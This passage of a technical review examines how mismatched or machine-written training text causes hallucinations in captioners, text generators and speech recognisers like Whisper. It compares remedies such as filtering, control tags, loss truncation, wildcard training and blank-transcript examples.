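| LLaVA 1.6 (7 billion parameters) | 118 | 6.5 | 17.0% |
| Share-Captioner | 154 | 6.5 | 19.7% |

The share of mentioned objects that were absent from the image was about the same in all three. Because the new captions mention more objects, each contains about 1.1 to 1.3 absent ones on average, compared with 0.4 for the original text. GPT-4o's mistakes may account for part of all three rates and make them look more alike than they are. The comparison covers only objects, so it doesn't count the names, dates and places that rewriting removes.

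Errors in machine-written captions are also more likely to repeat than errors in scraped text. Thousands of people wrote the alt text in a web collection, and they made different mistakes. If one model writes all the captions, it can make the same mistake whenever a certain kind of image comes up. *Symbal* (Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2026) calls these errors systematic misalignments and introduces a program to find them. The program groups sentences with similar meanings from all the captions in a dataset, and a model scores how well each group fits its images. The program then takes the worst-fitting group and looks for a feature that its images share. Varma and colleagues tested it on 420 datasets, each with one error that they had added. In 63.8% of them, the program's top five guesses included both the error and the associated image feature.

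They then ran it on 10,000 captions from ShareGPT4V and found that many mentioned a white tablecloth that wasn't there. This error was 17.2 times more likely when the image contained a table. A high ratio is unsurprising, since a captioner has little reason to mention a tablecloth when there is no table. To predict the effect on a model trained on these captions, we would need to know e(x) for tables, which is the share of pictures with tables whose captions mention a false tablecloth. We can't work that out from the ratio alone. More surprisingly, LLaVA-1.5 was 3.1 times more likely to mention a nonexistent handbag in its captions when the picture contained a bus.

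Varma and colleagues used the same model both to find and to measure these patterns, although they report that its judgements agreed closely with people's. They warn that a model trained on such captions is likely to learn the false association, but they did not train one to test this. Experiments with added noise suggest that their concern is justified, because the small speech recogniser hallucinated most when many bad pairs shared the same target text. A translation teacher with this fault also added many more hallucinations to its student's training data than a clean teacher did.

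### When a correct caption is too detailed

Replacing a weak captioner with a stronger one should reduce false statements. It can also create a new mismatch, because the stronger model may describe things that the model being trained cannot detect.

In *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-VL-8B write detailed descriptions of randomly chosen images. They fine-tuned the older LLaVA-1.5-7B on 2,500, 5,000, 7,500 or 10,000 of these descriptions and tested it on POPE, the set of yes-or-no questions about objects. Qwen3-VL scored 88.91%, and LLaVA scored 85.87% before the extra training. Fine-tuning on 2,500 descriptions lowered LLaVA's score, and each larger set lowered it further. Two measures of hallucination in written descriptions also got worse.

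In one example, the stronger model mentions a mouse near a laptop, a green glass object in a corner and a floor lamp in the background. After training on such descriptions, LLaVA did not learn to find small objects like these and instead described a mirror above the fireplace, a poster and a blue wall, none of which existed.

As with a speaker's name that a transcriber knew from the programme notes, the target text depends on information that the model doesn't have. Suppose that a small dark shape beside a laptop is a mouse in 70% of pictures, and that the teacher can distinguish these pictures from the rest but the student can't. The teacher's captions mention a mouse only when there is one. The student minimises its loss by giving "mouse" a probability of 70%, so greedy decoding names a mouse every time, including in the 30% of pictures without one. Checking the captions against the images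 would not have removed any of them, because they were all correct. More data would only bring the student's estimate closer to 70%. If the captions had said only "a laptop on a desk", the student would not have learned from them to add a mouse.

Chen and colleagues' results fit this explanation but don't rule out others. LLaVA may have learned some of Qwen3-VL's own mistakes. Training only on long descriptions could also have made LLaVA worse at answering short questions, whatever the descriptions contained. To separate these causes, researchers could train one copy of LLaVA on the full descriptions and another on the same descriptions without the details that LLaVA cannot detect. The earlier multiple-choice experiment gives the explanation some independent support, because Llama 2 also learned to guess when it was trained on correct answers to questions that it could not answer.

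Developers could trim the captions by asking the student about each detail. Another experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that this might work, because LLaVA often answers correctly when asked directly about an object it has invented. For example, it described a clock on a wall but answered "No" to "Is there a clock in the image?" The researchers had LLaVA describe 500 MSCOCO photographs, asked it about each absent object it had mentioned, and deleted those it then denied. The share of descriptions that mentioned an absent object fell from 49.0% to 36.0%.

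This probably makes trimming look better than it would be in practice, because they asked the student only about objects they already knew were absent. A developer without labels showing which objects are absent would have to ask about every object, and the student would also mark some present objects as absent. Deleting those would make the captions less informative, though it might be the right choice for a student that can't detect them. Chen and colleagues instead used the student's judgements to build preference data for further training.

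### When the caption is the input

Image generators learn from the same pairs in the opposite direction, with the caption as the input and the picture as the target, so false captions cause a different fault. If many captions mention a white tablecloth where the picture shows a bare table, the generator learns that these words often make no difference to the picture, and it may leave out the tablecloth when a user asks for one. When captions omit details, the generator learns to add things that the text doesn't mention. It has to do this to some extent, since no caption describes everything in a picture.

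Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the same image generator on captions of different quality and report that the differences affected its pictures throughout training. They also had LLaVA calculate the probability of each word in a caption from the earlier words, without the picture. Invented words tended to have higher probabilities than the rest, as we would expect if they came from the language prior. The two groups' probabilities overlapped a lot, so the researchers reduced a word's influence only if its probability was above a threshold. They report that the generator then followed its instructions better. They also cite earlier work in which a very small amount of caption noise improved image generators, so removing every error may not be necessary.

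### Speech recognisers that learn from Whisper

In speech recognition, the machine-written text is often a transcript by Whisper. In *Distil-Whisper*, Gandhi, von Platen and Rush (2023) used such transcripts to train a smaller, faster version of Whisper large-v2. They had large-v2 re-transcribe 21,170 hours of speech that already had transcripts. They trained the smaller model on the new transcripts, or pseudo-labels, partly because these had a consistent format. To remove hallucinations, they calculated the word error rate between each pseudo-label and the original transcript and dropped the clip if the rate was above a set limit. They tried several limits in short training runs.

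| Highest error rate allowed | Clips removed | Student's average WER |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 13.4% |
| 80% | 6.2% | 12.1% |
| 20% | 24.2% | 11.7% |
| 10% | 45.4% | 11.4% |
| 5% | 60.3% | 11.4% |

They chose a 10% cutoff, which removed almost half of the data. But most of the improvement came from removing the worst 6.2%, where the two transcripts had little in common.

This check needs an existing transcript, which most speech on the web doesn't have. In *Moonshine*, Jeffries, King and colleagues (2024) therefore used Whisper large-v3 to transcribe the recordings for training their small recogniser. If a recording had captions, they trained on those and used Whisper's transcript only to check them. If it had none, they trained on Whisper's transcript unless its average log-probability fell below a threshold, as it did for most of the hallucinations they had seen. Memorised credits can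 pass a similar test in Whisper's own silence filter, so some could have passed this one too.

NVIDIA built a longer series of checks for its Granary collection, which covers 25 European languages. Koluguri, Sekoyan and colleagues (2025), in *Granary*, describe the steps:

- A speech detector finds the parts with speech, so that Whisper large-v3 has fewer chances to write over silence.
- Whisper processes each recording twice, first to identify the language and then to transcribe it. If the language isn't the expected one, the clip is out.
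- Rules remove transcripts with repeated phrases, implausibly long words or phrases that Whisper often hallucinates. One phrase on the French list is "Sous-titrage Société Radio-Canada", a subtitle credit to Canada's public broadcaster.
- Further rules remove clips with too much or too little text for their length.
- A language model corrects the punctuation and capital letters. If it changes more than 5% of the characters, Whisper's version stays.

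These steps kept 643,000 of about 1.06 million hours. Koluguri and colleagues trained one recogniser on 14,000 hours of English from Granary and another on 23,500 hours of the same kind of speech from MOSEL, which also uses Whisper's transcripts but filters them less strictly. Their average error rates were 12.57% and 12.68%, so the stricter filtering gave about the same accuracy with 40% less training data. It may also have removed some good clips, because the list of suspicious phrases includes "Thank you very much" and much of Granary comes from the European Parliament, where speakers often say this.

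### Do the students also write over silence?

Zolkepli argues that this kind of filtering hides Whisper's fault without fixing it. When Whisper writes a credit over silence, the filter removes the whole clip, so the student trains on neither the bad transcript nor the same silence with a blank one. Zolkepli expects the student to copy Whisper's good behaviour on speech and keep its bad behaviour on silence.

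Log loss, the training objective, measures a model only on the inputs in its training data. If that data contains no silent clips, the loss is the same whether the model would write a credit for a silent clip or write nothing. Its output on silence then depends on its starting weights and on how it generalises from speech.

The second part depends on how the developers built the student. Gandhi and colleagues copied Whisper's whole encoder and the first and last of its 32 decoder layers, then trained the student to match Whisper's probability for every possible next token. Whisper's habits could easily survive this process. Jeffries and colleagues trained Moonshine from scratch, so it could learn a particular credit only from a transcript that contained it. If the filter removed every such transcript, Moonshine might still write something over silence, but nothing in its training would lead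 it to write Whisper's credits.

Moonshine is evidence that a gap in the training data can cause a fault by itself. It tends to repeat tokens on clips shorter than a second, which pushes its error rate above 100%. Jeffries and colleagues suggest that this happens because such clips make up less than 0.5% of the training data. These clips contain speech, such as "Yes" or "Okay", so they don't show what Moonshine does with silence.

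Whisper large-v3 offers the most direct evidence on silence. Large-v2 transcribed about four fifths of large-v3's training audio, so large-v3 learned partly from the older model's output. The available measurements of Distil-Whisper come from recordings of speech. In *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini compare transcripts from many recognisers with the correct text and mark the hallucinations.

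| Student | What the test counted | Large-v2 | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-v3 | Words written over room tone | 85.7% | 61.9% |
| Large-v3 | Words written over music | 98.7% | 97.0% |
| Large-v3 | Words written over other sounds | 98.8% | 89.9% |
| Distil-Whisper | Inserted words in long recordings | 3.3% | 2.1% |
| Distil-Whisper | Hallucinations in meetings | 15.8% | 11.2% |
| Distil-Whisper | Hallucinations in air traffic control | 19.6% | 29.6% |

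Large-v3 kept most of the fault, as expected from Zolkepli's argument. But it also trained on noisy web transcripts, and could have learned the fault again from those. OpenAI also doesn't describe how it filtered the transcripts that large-v2 generated, so large-v3 is not a clean test of filtering.

The results for Distil-Whisper are mixed. Gandhi and colleagues found that it produced fewer inserted words and about 22% fewer repeated five-word phrases than large-v2. They note that Whisper hallucinates most in long recordings with a lot of silence between utterances, so this is some evidence that Distil-Whisper did not inherit all of Whisper's tendency to hallucinate. But on Atwany and colleagues' 13 test sets, Distil-Whisper hallucinated less often than large-v2 on six, more often on six and equally often on one. GPT-4o mini agreed with a human rater on only 60% of transcripts, while two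 human raters agreed on 71%, so the smaller differences mean little.

A better test would be to run Distil-Whisper and large-v2 on the same silent clips, count how often each writes words, and compare the phrases. If Distil-Whisper wrote the same credits, it probably inherited them from large-v2. If it wrote something else, the lack of silent training examples would be a more likely cause.

We can't tell from NVIDIA's Canary-1B-v2, which was trained largely on Granary, whether machine-written text solves the problem, because its training data also included 36,000 hours of non-speech audio with blank transcripts. Sekoyan, Koluguri and colleagues (2025) added this audio, as they report in *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3*, because they suspected that Whisper's transcripts might pass on hallucinations. The audio came from clips that Granary's filters had removed, so a small part of the discarded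 material was used after all, with the correct target text.

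## Can a model train on mismatched pairs without copying them?

Filtering and rewriting both change the data before training starts. Developers can also keep all the pairs and change what the model learns from them. They can label each pair with a control tag, an extra input that indicates how well the pair matches, or they can ignore or give less weight to the pairs and words that look wrong.

### Control tags

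Without tags, a model copies the overall share of mismatched pairs for an input, e(x). With a tag z, it can learn a separate share for each value of the tag:

p(y | x, z) = (1 − e(x, z)) · p_matched(y | x, z) + e(x, z) · p_mismatched(y | x, z)

When the model is in use, the developer always sets z to the value for well-matched pairs. Suppose again that 70 of every 100 clips of some kind have the right transcript and 30 have a request to subscribe. If a scoring program gives the wrong tag to one in ten of each, the "well matched" group contains 63 right transcripts and 3 requests. A model that copies these proportions writes the request 4.5% of the time instead of 30%. It has still learned to write the request, but mostly when z is set to the value for mismatched pairs.

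Filippova tried this on WikiBio, the biographies paired with tables of facts. She scored each target sentence for unsupported content, sorted the scores into five bands and added a tag for the band to the table. One of her two scores is the word-overlap measure that she also used for filtering, which gives the share of the target's words that are missing from the table. The other is the share that her comparison of two models marks as unsupported, where the first model has the table and the second only the earlier words. For a target of T words, where yₜ is the actual word at position t and ŷₜ is the first model's top prediction:

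model score = (1 / T) × number of words where ŷₜ ≠ yₜ and P(yₜ | earlier words) > P(yₜ | earlier words, table)

In her "french writer" example, the target is a first and last name followed by "is a french writer", and the table gives the name and profession but not the nationality. After "is a", the model with the table favors "writer" and might give "french" a probability of 1%, while the model without the table might give it 3%, so "french" counts as unsupported. If no other word does, the model score is 1/6, or 17%. The overlap score is 50%, because "is" and "a" are missing from the table too. Counting these two words matters less than the gap between the scores suggests, because the bands depend on how sentences rank against each other and nearly all sentences contain such words.

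Three people rated each model's sentences for 200 tables.

| Model | Faithful | Faithful or mostly faithful | Fluent | Table cells covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tag | 51% | 67% | 90% | 4.5 |
| Tag from word overlap | 76% | 82% | 93% | 4.3 |
| Tag from the two models | 66% | 80% | 96% | 4.5 |

Both tags made the output much better grounded, and the tag based on the two models did so without reducing the number of facts covered. The overlap tag may have partly taught the model to write short sentences. Filippova notes that this tag may mark the shortest fifth of the training data, and the model's output with it averaged 17.8 word pieces, compared with 18.7 with the other tag.

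The overlap tag can be compared fairly directly with filtering, because its best band covers the cleanest 20% of the pairs, the same pairs used to train the filtered model. The tagged model also trained on the other 80%, and it scored higher on PARENT, with 79.5 against 76.3 for precision and 40.9 against 37.7 for recall. The model therefore learned something useful from the noisier pairs, probably how to read the tables and write fluent sentences about them.

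### Alignment levels for web images

Kang and colleagues used the same idea for alt text. They divided the range of CLIP similarities in CC3M into eight equal levels and gave the captioner each pair's level along with the image. They then compared this captioner with three others of the same design, without training any of them on the human captions in the test sets.

| Training method | CIDEr on MSCOCO | CIDEr on NoCaps |
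|---|---|---|
| All pairs treated alike | 47.6 | 41.6 |
| Each pair's loss weighted by its CLIP similarity | 50.9 | 43.9 |
| Pairs below a fixed similarity discarded | 54.7 | 49.0 |
| Tagged, with level 7 in use | 62.0 | 54.9 |

Weighting probably helped least because it only reduces the influence of bad pairs. In the example with 70 correct transcripts and 30 requests, giving the transcripts a weight of 1.2 and the requests 0.5 would still leave the request with a probability of 15%.

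The tagged captioner also did better than one trained on partly rewritten data, which scored 55.1 on MSCOCO. Kang and colleagues trained that captioner by adapting BLIP's method to work without human captions. When they trained the filtered and tagged captioners further on MSCOCO's human captions, the gap between the two on MSCOCO narrowed to three points, 126.1 against 129.1. Tags may therefore matter less to a developer who has plenty of clean captions for a final stage of training.

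In another test, they used a CLIP model to find each caption's original photograph among the others. It succeeded with 40.0% of the tagged captioner's captions and 34.6% of the human ones. This result is harder to interpret because the same version of CLIP had set the alignment levels, so the captioner had learned to write text that this model scores highly.

The top setting, level 8, was not the best and scored only 53.5 on MSCOCO, perhaps because few pairs have such high similarity. Setting the tag to the lowest level, which had just 21 training pairs, gave a score of 52.8, much better than levels 2 and 3. On 10 million web pairs with no prior CLIP filtering, level 6 was best at 32.6, compared with 29.3 for filtering and 27.5 for the plain captioner. A developer therefore needs some good captions to choose the setting, even if the model never trains on them.

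To see what happened to the bad captions, Kang and colleagues trained the models for longer, until they had memorised much of the data. They then counted how often each model's output for a training image exactly matched its web caption.

| Model | Copies of poorly matched captions | Copies of well-matched captions |
|---|---|---|
| No tag | 5,350 | 8,092 |
| Tagged, level 3 | 10,527 | 225 |
| Tagged, level 5 | 939 | 4,882 |
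| Tagged, level 7 | 47 | 10,562 |

At level 7, the tagged model hardly ever repeated a poorly matched caption. It had still memorized them, since at level 3 it repeated about twice as many as the plain model. This is strong evidence that tags can separate text that belongs to another image from text that fits. The evidence is weaker for a single invented object, because CLIP similarity, exact copies and CIDEr would all mostly miss it.

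### Dropping the pairs with the highest loss

Kang and Hashimoto wanted a method that needs no separate alignment score. Log loss makes a model copy bad pairs because the penalty for giving a text too little probability has no upper limit. They therefore looked at total variation distance, which does have a limit:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(y | x) − q(y | x)|

Total variation distance runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well an ideal judge could distinguish the model's texts from those in the data. In the example where 30% of the texts are requests to subscribe, a model that never writes the request has an infinite log loss but a distance of only 0.3. Copying the data exactly would still give the lowest distance, 0, so total variation does not itself favour the cleaner model. It only limits the penalty for ignoring bad pairs to their share of the data.

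Total variation is difficult to train on directly. But if p_c is the data that remains after dropping a share c of the pairs, the distance obeys this limit:

TV(p, q)² ≤ ½ KL(p_c ‖ q) + 2c + c²

A developer can therefore train with ordinary log loss on the remaining pairs and still limit the model's total variation distance from the full data. If a model fits 90% of the data perfectly and gives the other 10% no probability, its KL divergence from the full data is infinite, but its total variation distance is 0.1. The formula gives an upper bound of 0.46 on that distance.

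The formula holds whichever pairs the developer drops. Kang and Hashimoto chose those with the highest loss, because headlines with facts missing from the article had a higher loss on average, and more than 80% of headlines with a loss above 40 contained such facts. Their method, loss truncation, has three steps:

1. Train normally on all the data for a while, since early losses reveal little about which pairs are bad.
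2. Record the losses of the last 10,000 examples and find the cut-off above which a share c of them falls.
3. Continue training, but skip any example whose loss is above the cut-off, and update the cut-off regularly.

The headline experiment set c to 0.6, which is too high for the formula to guarantee anything, because it limits the distance to 1.25 and the distance can never exceed 1. This setting also drops 60% of the headlines. Only about 35% had new facts, so at least two in five of the dropped headlines were probably fine.

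Crowd workers rated how much of each headline's information was in the article, and the truncated model still scored highest. Its headlines averaged 3.79, compared with 3.63 for the journalists' own, 3.51 for an ordinary model with beam search and 2.96 for an ordinary model with sampling. For one article about floods in southern Africa, the sampled headlines included "earthquake kills ## in southern africa", where ## stands for a number.

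These ratings don't isolate the effect of truncation, because the researchers applied an extra selection step only to the truncated model. For each headline, they sampled many candidates from that model and picked one at random from the most probable tenth. In a separate test without this selection, truncation raised a measure of quality based on human judgements from 0.58 to 0.70 and lowered a measure of variety from 0.98 to 0.88. Truncation alone therefore seems to improve quality, though that test did not measure factual accuracy.

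### Does a high loss mean that a pair is mismatched?

Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, tested the assumption on five datasets for summarising or simplifying text. They counted an output as hallucinated if it contained a name, number, date or medical condition that was missing from the source. In the table, "names only" means the cut-off used only the loss on items of these types. The last column shows ordinary training after deleting every target sentence with an unsupported item.

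| Dataset | Ordinary training | Loss truncation | Loss truncation, names only | Unsupported sentences deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane (medical reviews) | 69.3% | 42.7% | 20.6% | 42.1% |
| MedEasi (medical text) | 35.7% | 4.6% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| ASSET (simplified sentences) | 17.0% | 14.2% | 6.9% | 12.8% |
| CNN/DailyMail (news) | 68.1% | 58.8% | 61.3% | 32.0% |
| XSum (news) | 76.9% | 72.6% | 75.5% | 70.0% |

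Loss truncation helped on every dataset, but only a little on three of them. Flores and Cohan traced the small gains to overlapping losses. After one pass through the data, targets with unsupported items had a higher average loss than the rest, but no cut-off could separate the two groups. The ordinary words in a sentence outnumber the names and dates, so they largely determine its loss. Many Cochrane summaries, for example, contain the phrase "The evidence is current to" followed by a date that the source lacks. The model soon learns to predict the phrase, so only the date has a high loss. Using only the loss on names and dates cut the Cochrane rate to 20.6%, but it also halved the summaries' word overlap with the references, so some of the gain may have come from the summaries leaving out information.

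On XSum, the assumption failed even for individual names and dates. After one pass, the unsupported ones had a lower average loss (0.95) than the supported ones (1.35). An unusual surname can be hard to predict even when the article contains it, while a year or a well-known city may be easy to guess. The starting model had also already trained on XSum, so it may have learned which details journalists tend to add. That could also explain why deleting the unsupported sentences, which left about 111,000 of 204,000 pairs, hardly lowered the rate.

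Filippova's second score compares the losses with and without the input, which should help with rare but correct words. The figures in this table are invented.

| Text | Loss without the input | Loss with the input | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual surname that is in the article | 12 | 4 | −8 |
| "Thursday", which is not in the article | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0 |
| "Thanks for watching" over silence | 6.2 | 1.1 | −5.1 |

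A cut-off based on the loss with the input would drop the surname sooner than "Thursday". The difference between the losses with and without the input ranks the two words correctly, because the article makes the surname much more likely and doesn't help predict the day. But the difference also makes the stock phrase look well matched to silent clips. If the phrase is the transcript of 0.2% of all clips and a third of silent ones, silence makes it more likely.

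Loss truncation has the same weakness. In the thinned set of silent segments, "thanks for watching" made up 33% of the transcripts and blanks made up 13%. A model that reproduced these proportions would have a loss of 1.1 on the phrase, 2.0 on a blank and 6.1 on each of the one-off lines. Loss truncation drops the examples with the highest loss first, so it would remove the one-off lines, then the correct blanks, and the phrase last.

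The quality of the scoring model matters too. *Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence* (2026) uses the difference in loss to match 100 images of document pages with their texts. A model with ordinary text pretraining ranked the right text first for 64% of the images, and a model with additional visual pretraining did so for 99%. The first model gave some texts good scores whatever the image was.

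### Working word by word

Tags and loss truncation treat a whole pair as good or bad, although a sentence with one invented detail may otherwise be accurate. Rebuffel, Roberti and colleagues (2021), in *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation*, labelled single words instead. Their program scores each word by whether it is in the table or often occurs alongside the same table entries elsewhere in the data. It then averages the scores over each phrase and labels low-scoring phrases as unsupported. Measured against human labels on WikiBio, it found 60% of the unsupported words, and 81% of the words it flagged were unsupported.

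The simplest way to use such labels would be to give the flagged words no weight in the loss. Rebuffel and colleagues instead built a model with three decoders, for content, hallucination and fluency, and added up their internal states d with weights w:

d = w_c · d_content + w_h · d_hallucination + w_f · d_fluency

In the training sentence "Giuseppe Mariani was an Italian art director", the table does not support "Italian". For that word, the hallucination and fluency decoders each have a weight of 0.5, and the content decoder has a weight of 0. For the other words, the content decoder has the 0.5 weight and the hallucination decoder has 0. The content decoder can therefore learn from the rest of the sentence without learning to add a nationality. When the model generates text, the weights are 0.4 for content, 0.1 for hallucination and 0.5 for fluency.

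They compared this with ordinary training on sentences stripped of the flagged words. Raters judged the output for a sample of WikiBio tables.

| Writer | Fully factual | Fluent or mostly fluent | Table cells covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 32.0% | 98.7% | 4.47 |
| Model trained with flagged words deleted | 86.1% | 93.5% | 4.07 |
| Model with three decoders | 76.6% | 99.6% | 4.46 |

The model trained with the unsupported words deleted produced the most factual output, but partly because it wrote less. Given a table that listed a man as a professor, historian and encyclopedist, with his date of birth, it wrote only that he "is a professor". The model with three decoders included nearly as many facts as Wikipedia and was far better grounded.

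On ToTTo, a collection with even noisier sentences, the model with three decoders was fully factual 55.9% of the time, compared with 50.0% after deleting words, 32.4% with Filippova's overlap tag and 20.6% with ordinary training. These percentages are all consistent with a sample of 34 texts. If that was the sample size, the first two results differ by only two texts. The tag may have done badly because very few sentences were clean enough for the best band, so the model had few grounded sentences to learn from.

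Speech researchers have found a way to skip words without labelling them first. Gao, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *WST*, worked with a transducer, a type of recogniser whose training adds up the probabilities of all the ways to line up a transcript with the sound. They added routes that replace a word piece with a wildcard, at a fixed penalty. The wildcard's probability is the average over all the word pieces:

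P(wildcard) = (1 − P(blank)) / (number of word pieces)

With about 200 word pieces and a blank probability of 20%, the wildcard has a probability of 0.4%. If the transcript contains a word piece that nobody said, the recogniser may give it only 0.01%. Ignoring the penalty, the wildcard route then accounts for about 98% of the sum, and training hardly pushes the recogniser towards the false word piece. If the word piece is right and has a probability of 50%, the wildcard makes almost no difference. As with total variation, the loss from a wrong word piece has an upper limit.

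Gao and colleagues damaged the transcripts of 100 hours of audiobooks and measured the word error rate on clean test recordings.

| Damage to the training transcripts | Ordinary transducer | With wildcards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| False words inserted, at a rate of 70% | 14.6% | 7.8% |
| Words replaced, at a rate of 50% | 29.4% | 10.4% |
| Words replaced, at a rate of 70% | Training failed | 13.0% |

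Of these errors, inserted words are the closest to text that the input does not support, and the wildcards removed nearly all the harm from them. But the errors were artificial and scattered, which made them the easiest kind for this method to handle. A recogniser that had learned to associate silence with subtitle credits would give a credit a high probability there and would not use the wildcard.

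Kumar, Mohanta and Ghosh (2026), in *A Training Criterion with Token-Level Tolerance to Transcription Ambiguity*, applied wildcards to CTC models and real transcripts in 19 languages. Skipping word pieces instead of whole words gave better results than ordinary CTC training on all 25 tasks. They also had other people transcribe some recordings. On characters where these people disagreed with the original transcript, the new models gave more probability to skipping than ordinary CTC models did. This is better evidence that the method skips doubtful text than an error rate is, though most of the doubt concerned spelling and pronunciation, not invented content.

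### Tags in recent systems

Speech developers now use tags mainly for style. *Reverb* (2024), from the transcription company Rev, describes a recogniser with a setting between 0 and 1 that controls how closely it transcribes hesitations and repeated words. Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger (2026), in *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable*, argue that recognisers trained on mixed transcripts have already learned both a word-for-word style and a tidied one, and only need a way to select between them. They trained tags on English recordings that had a transcript in each style. The score for detecting hesitations and similar features also rose from 10% to 79% on German, which this training did not include, so a tag can work on inputs very different from those used to train it.

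To train an image generator, *Nucleus-Image* (2026) keeps alt text with a high alignment score, replaces alt text with a low one, and has a model expand alt text with a middling score while preserving names and other details. It also records which captions drew on web text, so that developers can select or mix them later. Preserving names makes sense when the caption is the input, but a captioner trained on the same pairs would learn to guess them.

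*MIRO* (Dufour, Degeorge and colleagues, 2025) gives an image generator several quality scores for each training picture and reports better pictures and faster training. *How far can we go with ImageNet for Text-to-Image generation?* (2025) tried the method on other data and found a smaller benefit of five points on a test of whether pictures match their descriptions. *Don't drop your samples!* (2024), which tags pairs with an alignment score, warns that unreliable scores can bias the generator.

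For language models trained on plain web text, the evidence on quality tags is mixed. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that web addresses sped up training but quality scores did not. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, got the same result with scores rounded to three levels. But with scores about ten times finer, their model needed only 60 billion tokens to match one trained on 100 billion without tags. The number of levels mattered much less for captions, where Kang and colleagues got nearly the same CIDEr score with 4, 8 or 16.

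These language-model experiments measure general knowledge and reasoning, and the quality scores rate how educational a page is. Fan and colleagues left the tag empty during testing, so they did not test whether a "high quality" setting improves the output. Training with tags can hurt a model's performance when users don't supply them. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with tags did worse on short prompts, because they had become less able to infer the missing information from so little text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) removes the tags for the last part of training so that the model can work without them.

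A tag for well-matched transcripts might also help a speech recogniser that outputs credits when the audio is silent, but only if silent clips with blank transcripts carried that tag. Developers couldn't use the overlap score or the error rate to assign it, because neither is defined for a blank text, so they would need a speech detector or a person to confirm that the clip is silent.

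## Can training reward a model for using its input, or for saying nothing?

A speech recogniser can learn to stay silent from empty-target examples, which are training pairs whose correct output is no text, such as room noise with a blank transcript. The target of such a pair is only the token that ends a text, so its log loss is:

loss = −log P(end of text | x)

Training on a blank transcript makes the model more likely to stop before it writes a word. The example with thinned silent segments had 60 blank transcripts, 150 copies of "thanks for watching" and 250 different lines. Another 100 blanks would make stopping the most likely first step, so greedy decoding would write nothing. With sampling, it would take about 7,500 extra blanks before the model wrote text for only 5% of silent segments.

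### Putting the silence back

Zolkepli points out that collections of machine-transcribed speech contain almost no empty targets, because their builders mostly start with recordings already trimmed to the speech and then filter out the clips on which Whisper hallucinated.

Sekoyan and colleagues added non-speech clips with blank transcripts to the training data for Canary-1B-v2, where they made up about 2% of the total. Canary also translates speech, so they gave each clip a random pair of languages to teach the model to output no text for silence, whichever languages a user selects. They compared the stages of training by error rates on speech and by translation quality, neither of which measures how much the blank transcripts reduced the text the model produces during silence.

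Zolkepli measured this for two Whisper models that the Malaysian group Mesolitica had fine-tuned for Malay on data that included non-speech audio. He also tested whether the models could still transcribe Whisper's stock phrases, such as "thanks for watching", when the audio actually contained them. The clips for this test used synthetic voices.

| Model | Words over non-speech sounds | Stock phrases recovered | WER on clear English | CER in a typical language |
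|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 89.9% | 69.8% | 3.5% | 7.5% |
| Whisper large-v3-turbo | 80.7% | 68.0% | 3.5% | 7.8% |
| Malay fine-tune of turbo | 9.3% | 41.1% | 10.6% | 125.9% |
| Whisper large-v2 | 98.8% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 9.7% |
| Malay fine-tune of large-v2 | 76.0% | 31.3% | 3.5% | 105.1% |

The turbo fine-tune produced by far the least text, but it missed most of the spoken phrases. Zolkepli concludes that it learned to avoid writing rather than to detect silence.

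The recovery figures alone don't prove Zolkepli's conclusion, because both fine-tunes had lost most languages other than Malay and would have missed many of the phrases anyway. The phrases come from 83 languages, and 92% of the clips are not in English. The large-v2 fine-tune recovered even fewer phrases than the turbo fine-tune, yet it still wrote words over most of the non-speech sounds. The conclusion is better supported by a test on clips in which a voice repeats something a fixed number of times, where the turbo fine-tune wrote nothing 58.0% of the time.

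### Teaching both answers

A model can do well on a training set of mostly blank clips without using the audio. If 77% of the clips are blank, a model that assigns a 77% probability to stopping for every input has a loss of only 0.26 on each blank clip. Zolkepli's remedy is to add recordings in which people or synthetic voices actually say the phrases that Whisper hallucinates. "Thanks for watching" is then the right transcript for some clips and the wrong one for others, and the model can only distinguish them by using the audio.

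He took 3,882 phrases that had appeared at least twice in Whisper's output for non-speech audio, had text-to-speech programs read them aloud, and kept the clips that a recogniser could transcribe. He then fine-tuned large-v3 in 33 ways, varying how many weights could change and how fast. He ran each version twice, once on 36,183 clips, 77% of them blank, and once with 22,845 spoken phrases added, which cut the share of blanks to 47%.

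Adding the phrases made the model write words for fewer non-speech recordings in 31 of the 33 pairs and recover more spoken phrases in 32. The table shows the original model and three of the pairs. Pair A includes the checkpoint that Zolkepli considers best.

| Fine-tune | Spoken phrases added | Words on non-speech recordings | Stock phrases recovered | WER on clear English | Average CER, 58 languages |
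|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.9% | 69.8% | 3.5% | 30.5% |
| A | No | 15.0% | 51.1% | 4.1% | 68.0% |
| A | Yes | 47.8% | 82.7% | 4.1% | 39.8% |
| B | No | 7.1% | 29.2% | 11.3% | 83.9% |
| B | Yes | 24.1% | 81.6% | 4.7% | 46.4% |
| C | No | 97.9% | 58.5% | 3.6% | 53.7% |
| C | Yes | 61.1% | 81.0% | 3.5% | 38.5% |

The best checkpoint also wrote words on only one of the 42 clips of room tone (2.4%), compared with 61.9% for the original. But the spoken phrases made the model write more over non-speech in two pairs, A and B. Zolkepli excludes these pairs when he counts only models with an error rate of 4.0% or less on clear English. Of the models that meet this limit, C with the spoken phrases wrote words on the smallest share of the recordings, but that share was still 61.1%. He had chosen these recordings because production models failed on them.

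All 66 fine-tunes were worse than the original across the 58 languages, and the best had an average CER of 38.1%. The spoken phrases roughly halved this damage in the typical pair. Each run lasted only 16,000 clips, so longer training might reduce the damage or increase it.

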